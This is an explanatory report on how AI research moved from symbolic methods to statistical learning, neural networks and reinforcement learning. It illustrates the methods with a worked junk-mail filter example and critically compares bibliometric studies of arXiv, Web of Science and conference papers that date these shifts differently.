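# How AI research moved from symbolic methods to machine learning, neural networks and reinforcement learning, 1990s to 2020s

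## The four kinds of method, and how a shift between them is counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs for tasks people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or playing chess. In the 1980s most AI researchers wrote down what a program should know, as facts and rules. By the 2000s most had programs work out their behaviour from examples. During the 2010s one family of these programs, neural networks, displaced the others, and in the 2020s developers came to train the largest networks further by rewarding them for good results. Published counts of the research literature give different dates for these changes, partly because of differences in what the names of the methods mean.

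AI methods divide most broadly into two families. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what software the European Union's AI Act covers, separate approaches that use knowledge encoded by human experts from those that learn from data. This report calls the first family symbolic methods. People write down facts, rules or logic, and a program applies them or searches through them. The second family is machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from fitting it to data. It includes statistical learning, neural networks and reinforcement learning, and a small example shows how these three differ.

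### Junk mail, sorted four ways

Take a mail program that must put every incoming message either in the inbox or in the junk folder.

The symbolic solution is a rule that somebody types in, such as "if the message contains the word 'click', put it in the junk folder". The programmer Paul Graham tried this rule on his own mail and reported in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that it would catch 79.7% of the junk and wrongly discard 1.2% of the rest. Anyone can read the rule and see why a message went where it did. A larger symbolic program chains hundreds or thousands of rules, so that the conclusion of one becomes a condition of the next. An expert system does this with the rules of a specialist, such as a doctor.

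Graham spent about six months writing rules for junk mail before he gave up on them. The last few percent of junk was very hard to catch, and whenever he made the rules stricter he lost more real letters. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, had already explained why rules suit this job badly. Few users can write robust ones, and the junk keeps changing, so somebody has to keep rewriting them. Such rules also usually label a message as junk or not, with no degree of confidence. Confidence matters because losing a real letter is far worse for the user than finding an advertisement in the inbox.

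Statistical learning, which means machine learning built on explicit probability models or statistical theory, replaces the yes or no with a probability. Suppose that a user has sorted 200 messages by hand, 100 junk and 100 ordinary (the figures are invented). The word "free" occurs in 40 of the junk messages and 5 of the ordinary ones. The word "meeting" occurs in 2 of the junk messages and 20 of the ordinary ones. Now a message arrives that contains both. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for reasoning back from evidence to its likely source, gives the chance that it is junk:

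$$P(\text{junk} \mid \text{free, meeting}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.40 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.40 \times 0.02 \; + \; 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.004}{0.009} \approx 0.44$$

The 0.5 is used because half the user's mail is junk and half is not, and the other numbers come from the word counts. With "free" alone, the probability of junk would have been 0.89, so "meeting" roughly halves it. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.02 assumes that the two words occur independently within junk mail. This assumption is false for real text, which is why the method is called naive Bayes.

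It works anyway. Sahami and colleagues trained a naive Bayes filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that had arrived later. Because losing a legitimate message is so serious, they had the filter discard a message only if the computed probability of junk was above 99.9%. Using only the words, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of what it discarded was junk. They then added about 35 phrases, such as "FREE!", and about 20 other clues, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu. The filter now caught 98.3% of the junk and discarded no legitimate mail. This last result rests on a small sample, though, since the published percentages imply that only about 76 of the test messages were legitimate and that the words-only filter had discarded five of them.

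Many of the extra phrases came from an existing set of hand-written rules, which the learned filter easily beat. People still proposed what the filter might look at, but the program used the data to choose which 500 clues to keep and how much each should count. Learning from data could also turn up clues that no person would have proposed. When Graham counted the words in about 4,000 junk messages and as many ordinary ones, he found that "ff0000", the code for bright red on a web page, was as strong a sign of junk as any pornographic term. He reported that his statistical filter missed fewer than 5 junk messages in 1,000 and lost no real mail, though he tested it only on his own correspondence.

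An artificial neuron gets its numbers differently. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies a message as junk if the sum is above zero. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed a famous early machine of this type, the Perceptron, in 1957. It read pictures through 400 light sensors and sorted them into two classes. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives a modern form of the Perceptron's training procedure. The sum should be at least 1 for a junk message and at most −1 for an ordinary one. If the sum is too low for a junk message, the procedure adds the inputs to the weights. If the sum is too high for an ordinary message, it subtracts them. Otherwise the weights stay the same.

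In this example, the neuron has two inputs, one for "free" and one for "meeting". Each input is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Both weights start at 0. The neuron is trained on two messages in turn, first a junk message with only "free" and then an ordinary one with both words.

| Message | Sum | Correction | Weight of "free" | Weight of "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | 0 | add | 1 | 0 |
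| Ordinary | 1 | subtract | 0 | −1 |
| Junk | 0 | add | 1 | −1 |
| Ordinary | 0 | subtract | 0 | −2 |
| Junk | 0 | add | 1 | −2 |
| Ordinary | −1 | none | 1 | −2 |
| Junk | 1 | none | 1 | −2 |

The second correction undoes the first one's change to the weight for "free". Hardt and Recht warn that a change which improves the answer on one message can worsen it on another. However, a theorem limits the number of mistakes whenever some set of weights can separate the two classes perfectly, and here five corrections are enough.

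A neural network joins many such units in layers, with the outputs of one layer becoming the inputs of the next. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. Sahami and colleagues had to think up their clues, and thought of most of the 20 or so non-phrase ones in a short meeting. The practical attraction of a deep network is that it can form its own clues from raw data, as the European Commission notes, but it typically needs a great deal of data.

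Reinforcement learning (RL) uses rewards instead of the right answers that both of these learned filters had for every training message. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), gives the standard vocabulary. An agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It has to find a policy, a way of choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. In the mail example, the agent is the mail program, the state is the message that has just come in, and the two actions are putting it in the inbox or in the junk folder. The designer might set the reward at +1 when the user leaves the message where it is, −1 when she has to delete junk from the inbox, and −10 when she has to move a legitimate message out of the junk folder.

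For messages that contain "free", the program keeps one estimate per folder of the reward it can expect. Both start at 0. After each message it moves the estimate for the folder it used a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + 0.1 \times (\text{reward} - \text{old estimate})$$

The first message goes to the junk folder, the user leaves it there, and the estimate for that folder rises to 0.1. The second message therefore goes there too, but it is a real letter and the user moves it out. The estimate drops to 0.1 + 0.1 × (−10 − 0.1) = −0.91. The estimate for the inbox is still 0, which is now higher, so the third message goes to the inbox. It is junk, and the inbox's estimate falls to −0.1. That is still well above −0.91, so after three messages the program favors the inbox for anything that contains "free".

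The program learns only about the folder it used. It must sometimes try the folder that looks worse, because otherwise a wrong estimate of that folder would never be corrected. RL researchers call this the tension between exploration and exploitation. The estimates also depend on how accurate the reward is. Graham remarked that the more junk people receive, the less likely they are to notice a real letter among it. If a user never opened the junk folder, the program would receive +1 for every real letter it put there.

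RL is a clumsy way to sort mail. With only two folders, the user's reaction practically reveals the right answer, and naive Bayes would make better use of it. RL is more useful where nobody can supply the right answer at each step. The European Commission's example is a robot arm that learns to grasp objects. Games are another case, since the reward may come only at the end, after dozens of moves, and the program has to assign credit to the earlier moves. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning I Multiarmed Bandits* do this for tic-tac-toe with nearly the same formula, moving the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the position that followed it.

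### Where the categories overlap

The four kinds of method overlap. "Neural network" describes what a model is made of, while "reinforcement learning" describes the signal that corrects it, which can be used with many kinds of model. The mail program above used reinforcement learning without a neural network, keeping its estimates in a table of two numbers. If a neuron replaced the table, with words as inputs and expected reward as output, the program would be an example of both reinforcement learning and a neural network.

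Today's language models combine the two on a very large scale. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a model, itself a neural network, in the vocabulary of RL: the text so far is the state, the next token (a word or a piece of one) is the action, and the model's probabilities for possible next tokens are the policy. RL on such a model can either estimate the value of actions and pick the best, as the mail program did, or adjust the policy directly. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the first approach, called value-based, takes extra design work with language models because a language model already has the form of a policy.

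Even statistical learning and neural networks are less distinct than their names suggest. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in the naive Bayes example into a sum. The word "free" then contributes ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.08, and "meeting" contributes ln(0.02/0.20), or −2.30. The total is −0.22, and a total below zero means ordinary mail. The neuron also used a weighted sum of the words present, with weights of 1 and −2. Naive Bayes calculates its weights from the counts in one pass, while the neuron learns them by correcting mistakes.

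People speak of these methods as rivals partly because their supporters were rivals. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), researchers long thought of symbolic AI and neural networks as mutually exclusive, and the two camps competed for the same funding with some animosity. The article also describes systems that use both, such as an OpenAI robotic hand that solved a Rubik's cube. A paper about that hand would count under both methods.

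Keyword searches can also misclassify papers. Sahami and colleagues described their filter as a simple "Bayesian network", which is a diagram of probabilities unrelated to neurons, so a search for "network" could wrongly count their paper as neural network research. The phrase "machine learning" can mislead too. The first international workshop under that name met in 1981, but Hardt and Recht find that its papers reflect the logic-based research of the day and seem to come from a different field. Counting those papers as machine learning in the modern sense would date the move away from logic several years too early.

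### From papers to percentages

Writers on such changes often borrow the word "paradigm" from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he used it broadly for everything a scientific community shares (its theories, instruments and values) and narrowly for a piece of research that others take as their model. Margaret Masterman, in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), counted at least twenty-one senses in Kuhn's 1962 book, so "paradigm shift" can mean anything from a new view of the world to a new piece of apparatus.

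Bibliometrics studies a field by counting its publications, words, authors and citations. To measure how common each method is, a researcher first chooses a corpus, or set of documents, such as all the papers at one conference or all the abstracts in one online archive. The researcher then lists terms for each method, such as "theorem proving" and "logic programming" for symbolic work. A program counts how many papers in each year contain at least one of a method's terms. Dividing that count by the total number of papers in the corpus that year gives the method's share.

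The division matters because AI research has grown so much. Here is an invented corpus at two dates, ten years apart:

| | First year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Papers on logic | 200 | 400 |
| Share on logic | 20% | 10% |

Papers on logic have doubled (middle row), but their share has fallen by half (last row) because the rest of the field grew faster. Either row read alone could mislead, and neither shows whether any researchers changed methods. The 200 authors from the first year could all still be working on logic, with newcomers writing everything else. Finding out would require following individual researchers from year to year.

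A method's share also depends on how papers that mention more than one method are counted. Suppose that, of the 4,000 later papers, 1,600 mention neural networks, 600 mention reinforcement learning, and 400 of these mention both. If a paper can count for more than one method, reinforcement learning has a share of 15%. If each paper must go into a single category, and the 400 mixed papers are put under neural networks, its share is 5%. It therefore helps to check which convention was used before relying on a reported trend.

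The list of terms can also mislead because authors tend to name what is new or disputed and leave out what readers take for granted. A method can become so common that its name appears in fewer abstracts, which looks the same on a graph as a decline in use.

The result also depends on what one counts. Counting papers gives a passing mention the same weight as a whole treatise. Counting words gives more weight to papers that dwell on a subject, but also to long or repetitive ones. Counting citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, measures how much attention a piece of work received from other researchers. Suppose three papers appear in a year. Two use the word "logic" five times each and receive ten citations each. The third uses "neural" sixty times and receives 300 citations. Logic leads two to one by papers, but neural networks lead sixty to ten by words and 300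 to twenty by citations.

Counting citations also makes a shift harder to date, because the counter can assign each citation to the year of the cited paper or the year of the citing paper. If a paper from 1986 goes largely unread until 2012, the first choice puts the rise of its method in the 1980s and the second puts it in the 2010s.

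## A count of 16,625 arXiv abstracts, 1993 to 2018

Karen Hao's *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019) counts words and papers but not citations. Hao, a reporter, wrote it for the magazine MIT Technology Review. She downloaded the abstract of every paper posted up to 18 November 2018 in the "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers for anyone to read.

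She measured single words by their frequency per 1,000 words of text, so a 200-word abstract that contains "logic" once scores 5. She measured methods by the share of each year's papers that mention them.

### The shifts Hao found

Hao calls the move from knowledge-based systems to machine learning the biggest shift in the data, and she dates it to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Knowledge-based systems are symbolic programs that run on hand-written rules. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" fell the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" rose the most. She says the shift happened because the ambitious 1980s projects to give machines common sense needed too many rules before they could do anything useful, while machine learning could extract the rules from data automatically.

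Single words are weak evidence for this. "Network" does not always mean a neural network, as the Bayesian junk-mail filter shows, and "performance" can describe a logic program as well as a learned one. The overall pattern is more convincing because several words moved in the expected direction. But Hao's word chart marks only the years from 2000 to 2018, so readers cannot use it to check the late 1990s.

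Hao's chart of methods starts earlier, in 1994, and covers neural networks, Bayesian networks, support vector machines (a statistical method for separating classes), evolutionary algorithms (which breed and select candidate solutions) and Markov methods (models in which the next state depends only on the current one). She describes steady competition among these through the 1990s and 2000s, until neural networks pulled ahead of the others from the early 2010s. She attributes this to the 2012 ImageNet contest, where a deep network won at image recognition by more than 10 percentage points.

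The last shift is the growth of reinforcement learning in the few years before 2018. Hao compares the share of abstracts that mention it with the share that mention any type of machine learning. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion at the board game Go, but DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016. Hao traces the growth to this match, but she mistakenly describes the opponent as the world champion and says the effect on researchers "was immediate". Any influence on other researchers began in 2016, so the data cover less than three years of it.

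### Thin early years

Hao notes that the archive's AI section goes back only to 1993, although the term "artificial intelligence" dates from the 1950s, and that the papers posted there each year are a fraction of the work in the field.

At first this fraction was tiny. The archive lists each section's papers by month, and the *Artificial Intelligence* list for November 1993 has two entries. Both come from the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, which had published its first article that August, according to the journal's own history. One is about programs that learn logic rules, so it belongs on both sides of the shift Hao was looking for. Even the list for June 2009 has only 38 entries.

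Small numbers make the shares unsteady. Suppose that the section receives 100 papers in a year and 10 of them mention neural networks. If those 100 were a random sample of the field's work, the usual 95% margin of error on the 10% share would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} \approx 0.06$$

The true share could then be from about 4% to 16%. With 3,000 papers, the highest figure marked on Hao's chart of yearly totals, the margin shrinks to about one percentage point. The early papers were also not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. Of Hao's three dates, the one for the move to machine learning is the least certain, because it falls in the years with the fewest papers.

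### Old papers with new dates

A paper's arXiv number begins with the year and month it arrived. That is usually close to when the authors wrote it, but some papers arrived decades after they were written.

The clearest case is the annual conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), where many researchers presented work on Bayesian networks. Its old proceedings entered the archive in bulk, mostly in reverse order of year. The index pages *UAI 2012 Proceedings* (2013), *UAI 2003 Proceedings* (2013), *UAI 2001 Proceedings* (2013) and *UAI 1997 Proceedings* (2013) show the delays, as do the archive's monthly lists for March 2012 and March and April 2013.

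| Year of the conference | When its papers reached the archive | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | March 2012 | about 2 years |
| 2012 | October 2012 | 2 months |
| 2003 | December 2012 | 9 years |
| 2001 | January 2013 | 11 years |
| 1997 | February 2013 | over 15 years |
| 1993 | March 2013 | about 20 years |
| 1986 | April 2013 | about 27 years |

Hao does not explain how she assigned papers to years, but she must have used the dates on which they arrived on arXiv. The AI section includes at least one paper from the 1986 conference, on controlling a helicopter's flight path. If she had used publication dates, her chart of yearly totals would have had to start in 1986 or earlier, but it starts in 1993. Her count therefore treats *A Bayesian Method for Constructing Bayesian Belief Networks from Databases* (2013) as research from 2013, although its references stop in 1990. It does the same with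 *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013), whose references stop in 1987.

There were enough of these papers to distort the count for the whole year. The AI section's *Artificial Intelligence* list has 216 entries for March 2013 and 384 for April. The lists for July, October, November and December that year have 76, 59, 49 and 81, an average of 66, and the list for March 2015 has 96. The increase also shows in computer science as a whole, for which *Article statistics for 2013* lists 1,488 new articles in April and 975 in May.

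At 66 papers a month, the section would have received about 800 in an ordinary year. March and April 2013 added roughly 470 more. Of the first 50 entries for March, 48 come from the 1993 conference. Seventeen of those 48 have Bayesian networks (also called belief networks) in their titles, and none has neural networks.

Suppose that 80 of the 800 ordinary papers mentioned neural networks, a share of 10%. Adding 470 old papers that do not mention them lowers the share to 80 out of 1,270, or about 6%. This lower starting point makes any later rise look steeper than it was. Bayesian networks also gain papers in 2013 that belong in the 1980s and 1990s.

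The rise of neural networks is still real, because monthly totals had returned to normal by the second half of 2013 and Hao's chart shows neural networks taking over from the other methods in the years that followed. But the bulk upload happened within about a year of the 2012 ImageNet contest, so her chart does not reliably show exactly when the rise began or how sudden it was.

The journal that supplied both papers in November 1993 also had articles listed on arXiv years after it published them. arXiv's monthly *Artificial Intelligence* list grew from 56 entries in May 2011 to 157 in June 2011, and the June list includes articles that the journal had published in 1999. The October 2011 list includes articles from 2006.

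The corpus includes articles from this journal under 1993, but it places at least some of the journal's 1999 and 2006 articles under 2011. If the journal supplied much of the 1990s corpus and then dropped out for a decade, the mix of authors in the section changed at about the time Hao saw the vocabulary change. Some of the fall in "logic" and "rule" could then come from the change in authors. Testing this would require dating every article by its year of publication and counting again.

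### Papers in other sections

The archive has a separate section for machine learning, whose list for April 2013 has 72 entries. Authors choose a main section for each paper and can cross-list it in others. In the AI section's list for March 2012, the first 44 of the 85 entries are main entries and the rest are cross-listed. Hao does not say whether her download included cross-listed papers. If it did not, she missed work such as "Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning", a 1999 article in the machine learning section's list for June 2011.

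Her count would have missed some papers either way. Five of the 57 papers from the 1997 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) do not appear in the AI section, even as cross-listings. One of them, "Update Rules for Parameter Estimation in Bayesian Networks", is plainly machine learning.

Gaps like these probably make machine learning look rarer than it was, and could make neural networks appear to rise later than they did. Hao notes that deep learning caught on first among researchers in computer vision, who have their own section of the archive. A count of the AI section would show the change only once people who post there took up deep learning, or vision researchers began to cross-list their papers.

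Hao also does not list the terms she searched for, and the choice makes a large difference for Bayesian networks. Of the 17 titles from 1993 that name this method, only six contain "Bayesian network" or its plural. The rest use "belief network", "Bayesian belief network" or "Bayes network". A search for "Bayesian network" alone could miss much of the early work, though some of those papers may use the phrase in their abstracts.

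### The forecast that deep learning would fade

Hao also used this history to make a forecast. MIT Technology Review first published the article with a subtitle stating that the era of deep learning "is coming to an end", wording that the website beSpacific copied. By January 2022, the magazine had changed this to "may come to an end".

The argument came from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who told Hao that AI researchers go through periods of heated competition between ideas and then all converge on one. Hao lists a dominant technique for each decade, and the right-hand column here adds the broader family it belongs to.

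| Period | Dominant technique, according to Hao | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks | Neural networks |
| 1970s | Various symbolic approaches | Symbolic methods |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems | Symbolic methods |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks | Statistical learning |
| 2000s | Support vector machines | Statistical learning |
| 2010s | Neural networks | Neural networks |

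Domingos expected the 2020s to be no different. He thought deep learning might soon give way to an older technique or to something entirely new, but he did not claim to know which.

Hao's 16,625 abstracts give this little support. They cover only the last three periods in the table, and she describes two of these as times of steady competition among several methods, which is hard to reconcile with one method dominating. Deep learning had not begun to decline in her data either. Robitzki nevertheless wrote in *Time to Upgrade*, an article for the news site Futurism, that the research community's attention was shifting away from deep learning. The growth of reinforcement learning was not evidence of such a shift, since AlphaGo used deep neural networks.

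The ten-year rhythm also depends on how finely one divides the methods. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a short run of cases into a probability. If a change has happened on *s* of *n* occasions, the estimated chance of a change on the next occasion is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The dominant technique could have changed five times over the six periods. By Hao's list it changed every time, so the estimated chance of another change in the 2020s is 6/7, or 86%. The family of techniques changed only three times, because knowledge-based systems are a kind of symbolic method, and Bayesian networks and support vector machines both belong to statistical learning. Counting by family lowers the estimate to 4/7, or 57%. In the three decades that the abstracts cover, the family could have changed twice and did so once, which gives an estimate of 50%.

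Deep learning is a broad family of techniques, so the lower figures are the fairer comparison. Domingos applies a rate of change to the whole of deep learning, though that rate comes partly from researchers replacing one technique with a close relative. Researchers can still be doing deep learning after they replace one kind of deep network with another, as they did when they adopted the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

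Even these estimates assume that a change is equally likely in every decade. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that economies of scale, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, may narrow the range of methods in AI research. A technique with many users, tools and trained staff is harder to displace, so the short periods for which earlier methods dominated may be a poor guide to how long a much more widely used method will last. This argument is about incentives and does not prove that deep learning is permanent.

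Deep learning had not faded by October 2026, when the leading AI systems, large language models, were still deep neural networks. The literature had also grown. *The Pulse of AI Research*, an anonymous web project, collected 105,983 papers from four sections of the archive for January 2025 to March 2026, more than six times as many as Hao had for 25 years of one section. That total covers every method, so it does not measure deep learning's share.

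A successor to deep learning could still appear before 2030. But if one took over in 2029, deep learning would have led for about 17 years, counting from the 2012 ImageNet contest, which is well over the ten years that would fit the pattern.

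## Citation and conference counts that give different dates

In Hao's abstracts, neural networks pulled ahead of other methods in the early 2010s. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) dates neural networks' return to the lead to the mid-1990s. This social history of AI draws on interviews with French researchers and on counts from Web of Science, a commercial index of scientific publications and the works they cite. The two dates are about 15 years apart mostly because the studies compared neural networks with different things.

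### The searches behind the mid-1990s date

Cardon and colleagues ran three searches in February 2018. "Connectionist" is their word for work on neural networks.

| Corpus | Publications | Search terms |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 27,656 | "artificial intelligence" |
| Symbolic | 65,522 | "expert system", "knowledge representation", "knowledge based system", "inference engine", "logic programming", "theorem prover", "search tree", "tree search", "minimax", "lisp", "prolog", "deductive database", "nonmonotonic reasoning", or "planning" together with "logic" |
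| Connectionist | 106,278 | "artificial neural network", "perceptron", "backprop", "Hopfield network", "Boltzmann machine", "autoencoder", "deep belief network", "deep learning", and "deep", "convolutional" or "recurrent neural network", with some abbreviations |

Some of these terms bring in the wrong papers. "Minimax" is a common term in statistics, and "lisp" can mean a speech defect as well as the programming language. Some papers also match both lists, such as DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo, which has "deep neural networks" and "tree search" in its title.

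The lists' omissions matter more. Neither list includes "Bayesian network", "support vector machine" or even "machine learning", so a paper on statistical learning enters the count only if it mentions one of the listed terms.

### Authors who share reference lists

Cardon and colleagues used the smallest corpus to draw a map of the 100 authors whom its papers cite most. The map rests on co-citation, which links two authors whenever a later paper refers to both of them. Suppose there are three later papers:

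- Paper 1 cites Minsky and Newell.
- Paper 2 cites Minsky, Newell, Hinton and LeCun.
- Paper 3 cites Hinton and LeCun.

Minsky and Newell appear together twice, and so do Hinton and LeCun. Every other pair, such as Minsky and Hinton, appears together once. If the map shows only links between pairs that appear together at least twice, it splits into two groups, even though the program had no information about which side each author was on.

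When Cardon and colleagues ran a program that looks for clusters of closely linked authors, the real map also split into two groups. One group includes the symbolic AI founders John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, and the other includes the neural network researchers David Rumelhart, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton.

The two groups only roughly match what researchers believed. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked symbolic AI for decades, is in the symbolic group because authors who discuss Minsky tend to discuss him too. The neural group includes Leo Breiman, known for decision trees, and Vladimir Vapnik, known for support vector machines, though neither method is a neural network. The map therefore separates symbolic AI from machine learning of every kind, while the two search lists compare symbolic AI with neural networks alone. The map also pools all years,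 so it cannot be used to date the shift between approaches.

### The ratio of cited work

For the dates, Cardon and colleagues counted the publications cited in the connectionist corpus and in the symbolic corpus, period by period, and divided one count by the other. They adjusted both counts for the total number of publications in Web of Science. If *N* is the number of cited publications for a given period and *W* is that total, the ratio is

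$$\frac{N_{\text{neural}}/W}{N_{\text{symbolic}}/W} = \frac{N_{\text{neural}}}{N_{\text{symbolic}}}$$

If *W* is the same in both halves, the adjustment cancels out, leaving the ratio of neural work to symbolic work. A value above 1 means neural work is ahead.

By this measure, neural work led in the 1940s and 1950s, when the field was small and was called cybernetics. Symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural work was clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s. Cardon and colleagues describe this second lead as "under the banner of deep learning", but the label is an anachronism for the 1990s because, by their own account, Hinton coined the term in 2006.

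The years on their chart are almost certainly those of the cited works, not of the papers that cite them. The chart runs from 1935 to 2005, but the first mathematical model of a neuron dates from 1943 and Rosenblatt's Perceptron from 1957, so papers matching the search terms are very unlikely to have existed in 1935.

This means that later citations can change the ratio for an earlier year. Suppose that researchers published 100 neural papers and 100 symbolic ones in 1998, and that by 2010 later authors had cited 50 of each. The ratio for 1998 is 1. If deep learning researchers then cite another 30 of the neural papers, and nobody cites any more of the symbolic ones, the ratio rises to 80/50, or 1.6. Cardon and colleagues searched in 2018, well into a wave of deep learning research. They do not separate old citations from recent ones, so we can't tell how much of the mid-1990s lead comes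 from recent citations.

### How both dates can be right

Hindsight may not be needed to explain the gap, though. Hao's chart of methods compares neural networks with other learning methods and has no line for symbolic AI. The ratio in *Neurons spike back* compares them with symbolic AI alone. An invented field shows what this does to the dates:

| Papers per year | 1990 | 1998 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
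| Symbolic methods | 200 | 100 | 80 |
| Neural networks | 100 | 150 | 900 |
| Other machine learning | 50 | 300 | 500 |

Neural networks had overtaken symbolic methods by 1998, but they still trailed other machine learning methods by two to one that year and did not overtake them until 2014.

The interviews in *Neurons spike back* fit this picture. Cardon and colleagues describe 1995 to 2007 as a bad time for neural network researchers, who had little institutional support and often had their papers rejected by conferences. Support vector machines worked very well on small datasets and had taken over much of machine learning. One computer vision researcher recalled that a paper on neural networks was unpublishable until about 2010. Web of Science holds too many such papers for that to be literally true, but the recollection is hard to reconcile with neural networks having dominated the field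 since 1995. The mid-1990s date is best read as the time when symbolic AI lost its lead, and the early 2010s as the time when neural networks beat the other learning methods.

The two studies also used different collections of papers. Web of Science covers all of science and engineering, so an engineer's paper on using a small neural network to predict wear in a machine part counts toward the neural side. Such a paper was unlikely to appear in the AI section of arXiv, particularly in its early years, when it held few papers. Cardon and colleagues note that after about 1970 researchers continued working on neural networks mostly outside AI. A count confined to AI would register that work late.

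The lists of terms skew the results in the same direction. The symbolic list has many terms that were common in the 1980s, such as expert systems, LISP and Prolog. Later symbolic researchers often wrote about ontologies (formal vocabularies of the things in a domain) or satisfiability solvers (programs that search for values that make a logical formula true). Neither term is on the list, so symbolic work after 1990 probably looks weaker than it was. Hao's terms are unpublished, so readers cannot check them in the same way.

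### Symbolic, learning and robotics papers to 2015

Another count from the same index gives a third date. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2019), the economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern asked whether deep learning was becoming a general tool for research. They found 98,124 AI publications up to 2015 in Web of Science, dropped those that combined fields, and sorted the remaining 95,840, which date from 1990 onwards.

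| Field | Publications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 58,853 | 61.4% |
| Robotics | 20,655 | 21.6% |
| Symbolic systems | 11,938 | 12.5% |
| General AI | the rest | about 5% |

All three named fields began the 1990s with fewer than 100 papers a year. Learning then grew steadily faster than the other two, and the gap widened most after 2009. Cockburn and colleagues connect this growth with the surprisingly good results of deep networks. But their learning field covers far more than deep learning, and the growth began three years before the 2012 ImageNet contest, so the contest result cannot have started it.

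The keywords Cockburn and colleagues used make the date hard to interpret. The learning list includes "knowledge representation and reasoning", which is the core of symbolic AI, and "Logic Theorist", the name of a symbolic program that Newell and Simon wrote in 1956. The symbolic list includes "natural language processing" and "pattern recognition", although by 2009 researchers in both areas relied heavily on learned models. It omits "expert system" and "logic programming". "Computer vision" counts as robotics, so a paper on neural networks for computer vision matches two fields. They dropped such papers, which are the ones in which deep learning first did well. They report that other versions of the keywords made no meaningful difference to the set of publications, but they do not show the alternatives.

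Their breakdown by subject, which compares 2004–2006 with 2013–2015, is more informative than the overall trend. The last two columns here, calculated from their counts, give learning's share of the three named fields combined.

| Subject | Learning papers, 2004–2006 | Learning papers, 2013–2015 | Share, 2004–2006 | Share, 2013–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | 63% | 65% |
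| Medicine | 231 | 516 | 58% | 76% |
| Biology | 258 | 600 | 67% | 78% |
| Neurology | 271 | 970 | 80% | 82% |

Within computer science, machine learning's share hardly changed. The number of machine learning papers grew by 18%, while the number in the symbolic field grew by 36%, perhaps because that field included papers on language and pattern recognition. The growth after 2009 happened largely in other sciences, where researchers took up methods that computer scientists already used. The 2009 date therefore marks the spread of machine learning, and is weak evidence of when AI researchers adopted it.

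Even the spread may look larger than it was, because some of the 970 neurology papers may have nothing to do with AI. The learning list includes "neural network" and "decision-making", and neurologists use both phrases for things that happen in brains.

A count of American papers alone would also date the shift later than a count of papers from other countries. Before 2000, learning made up about the same fraction of AI papers in the United States as elsewhere. The American fraction then fell well behind and caught up only around 2013. Cockburn and colleagues say this supports the view that American interest in learning rose and fell with fashion.

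The shift was much smaller in patents. Of 13,615 American AI patents from 1990 to 2014, 28% were for learning, 29% for symbolic systems and 40% for robotics. Learning patents grew faster only in the last few years of that period. Some delay is expected because patents take years to write and examine, but a count of patents alone in 2014 would have shown symbolic and learning methods nearly equal.

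### Two conferences, 1997 to 2017

The counts so far mix AI specialists with people who only use AI. *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues, looks at the specialists. They used the computer science index DBLP to collect every paper accepted between 1997 and 2017 at AAAI and IJCAI, two long-running general conferences, but they do not state how many papers there were. They used keywords from the proceedings to put each paper into one of 12 areas, so the shares add up to 100% every year.

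Only machine learning rose clearly over the whole period, and it rose fastest in the 2010s. Knowledge representation declined, and so did heuristic search, in which a program uses rules of thumb to explore possible solutions. Planning peaked around 2000, and work on systems of several interacting agents peaked around 2010. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also searched an archive of AI documents and found much the same trends.

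The conference counts are better evidence about AI researchers than the Web of Science counts, since everyone who submits to these conferences is trying to reach other AI researchers. But they cannot show when neural networks rose, because machine learning is a single area in them that includes both support vector machines and deep networks. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues attribute the steep rise of the 2010s mostly to deep learning and reinforcement learning, but that cannot be tested with their categories.

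The count leaves out NIPS and ICML, the main machine learning conferences, because DBLP had no keywords for them. A researcher who took up machine learning in 2000 might have started sending papers to NIPS and would then have dropped out of the count. Each paper is also assigned to only one area, so a paper on training a deep network to translate sentences could be counted under natural language processing. Both limitations make machine learning look smaller than it was, and the missing conferences could also make its rise look later.

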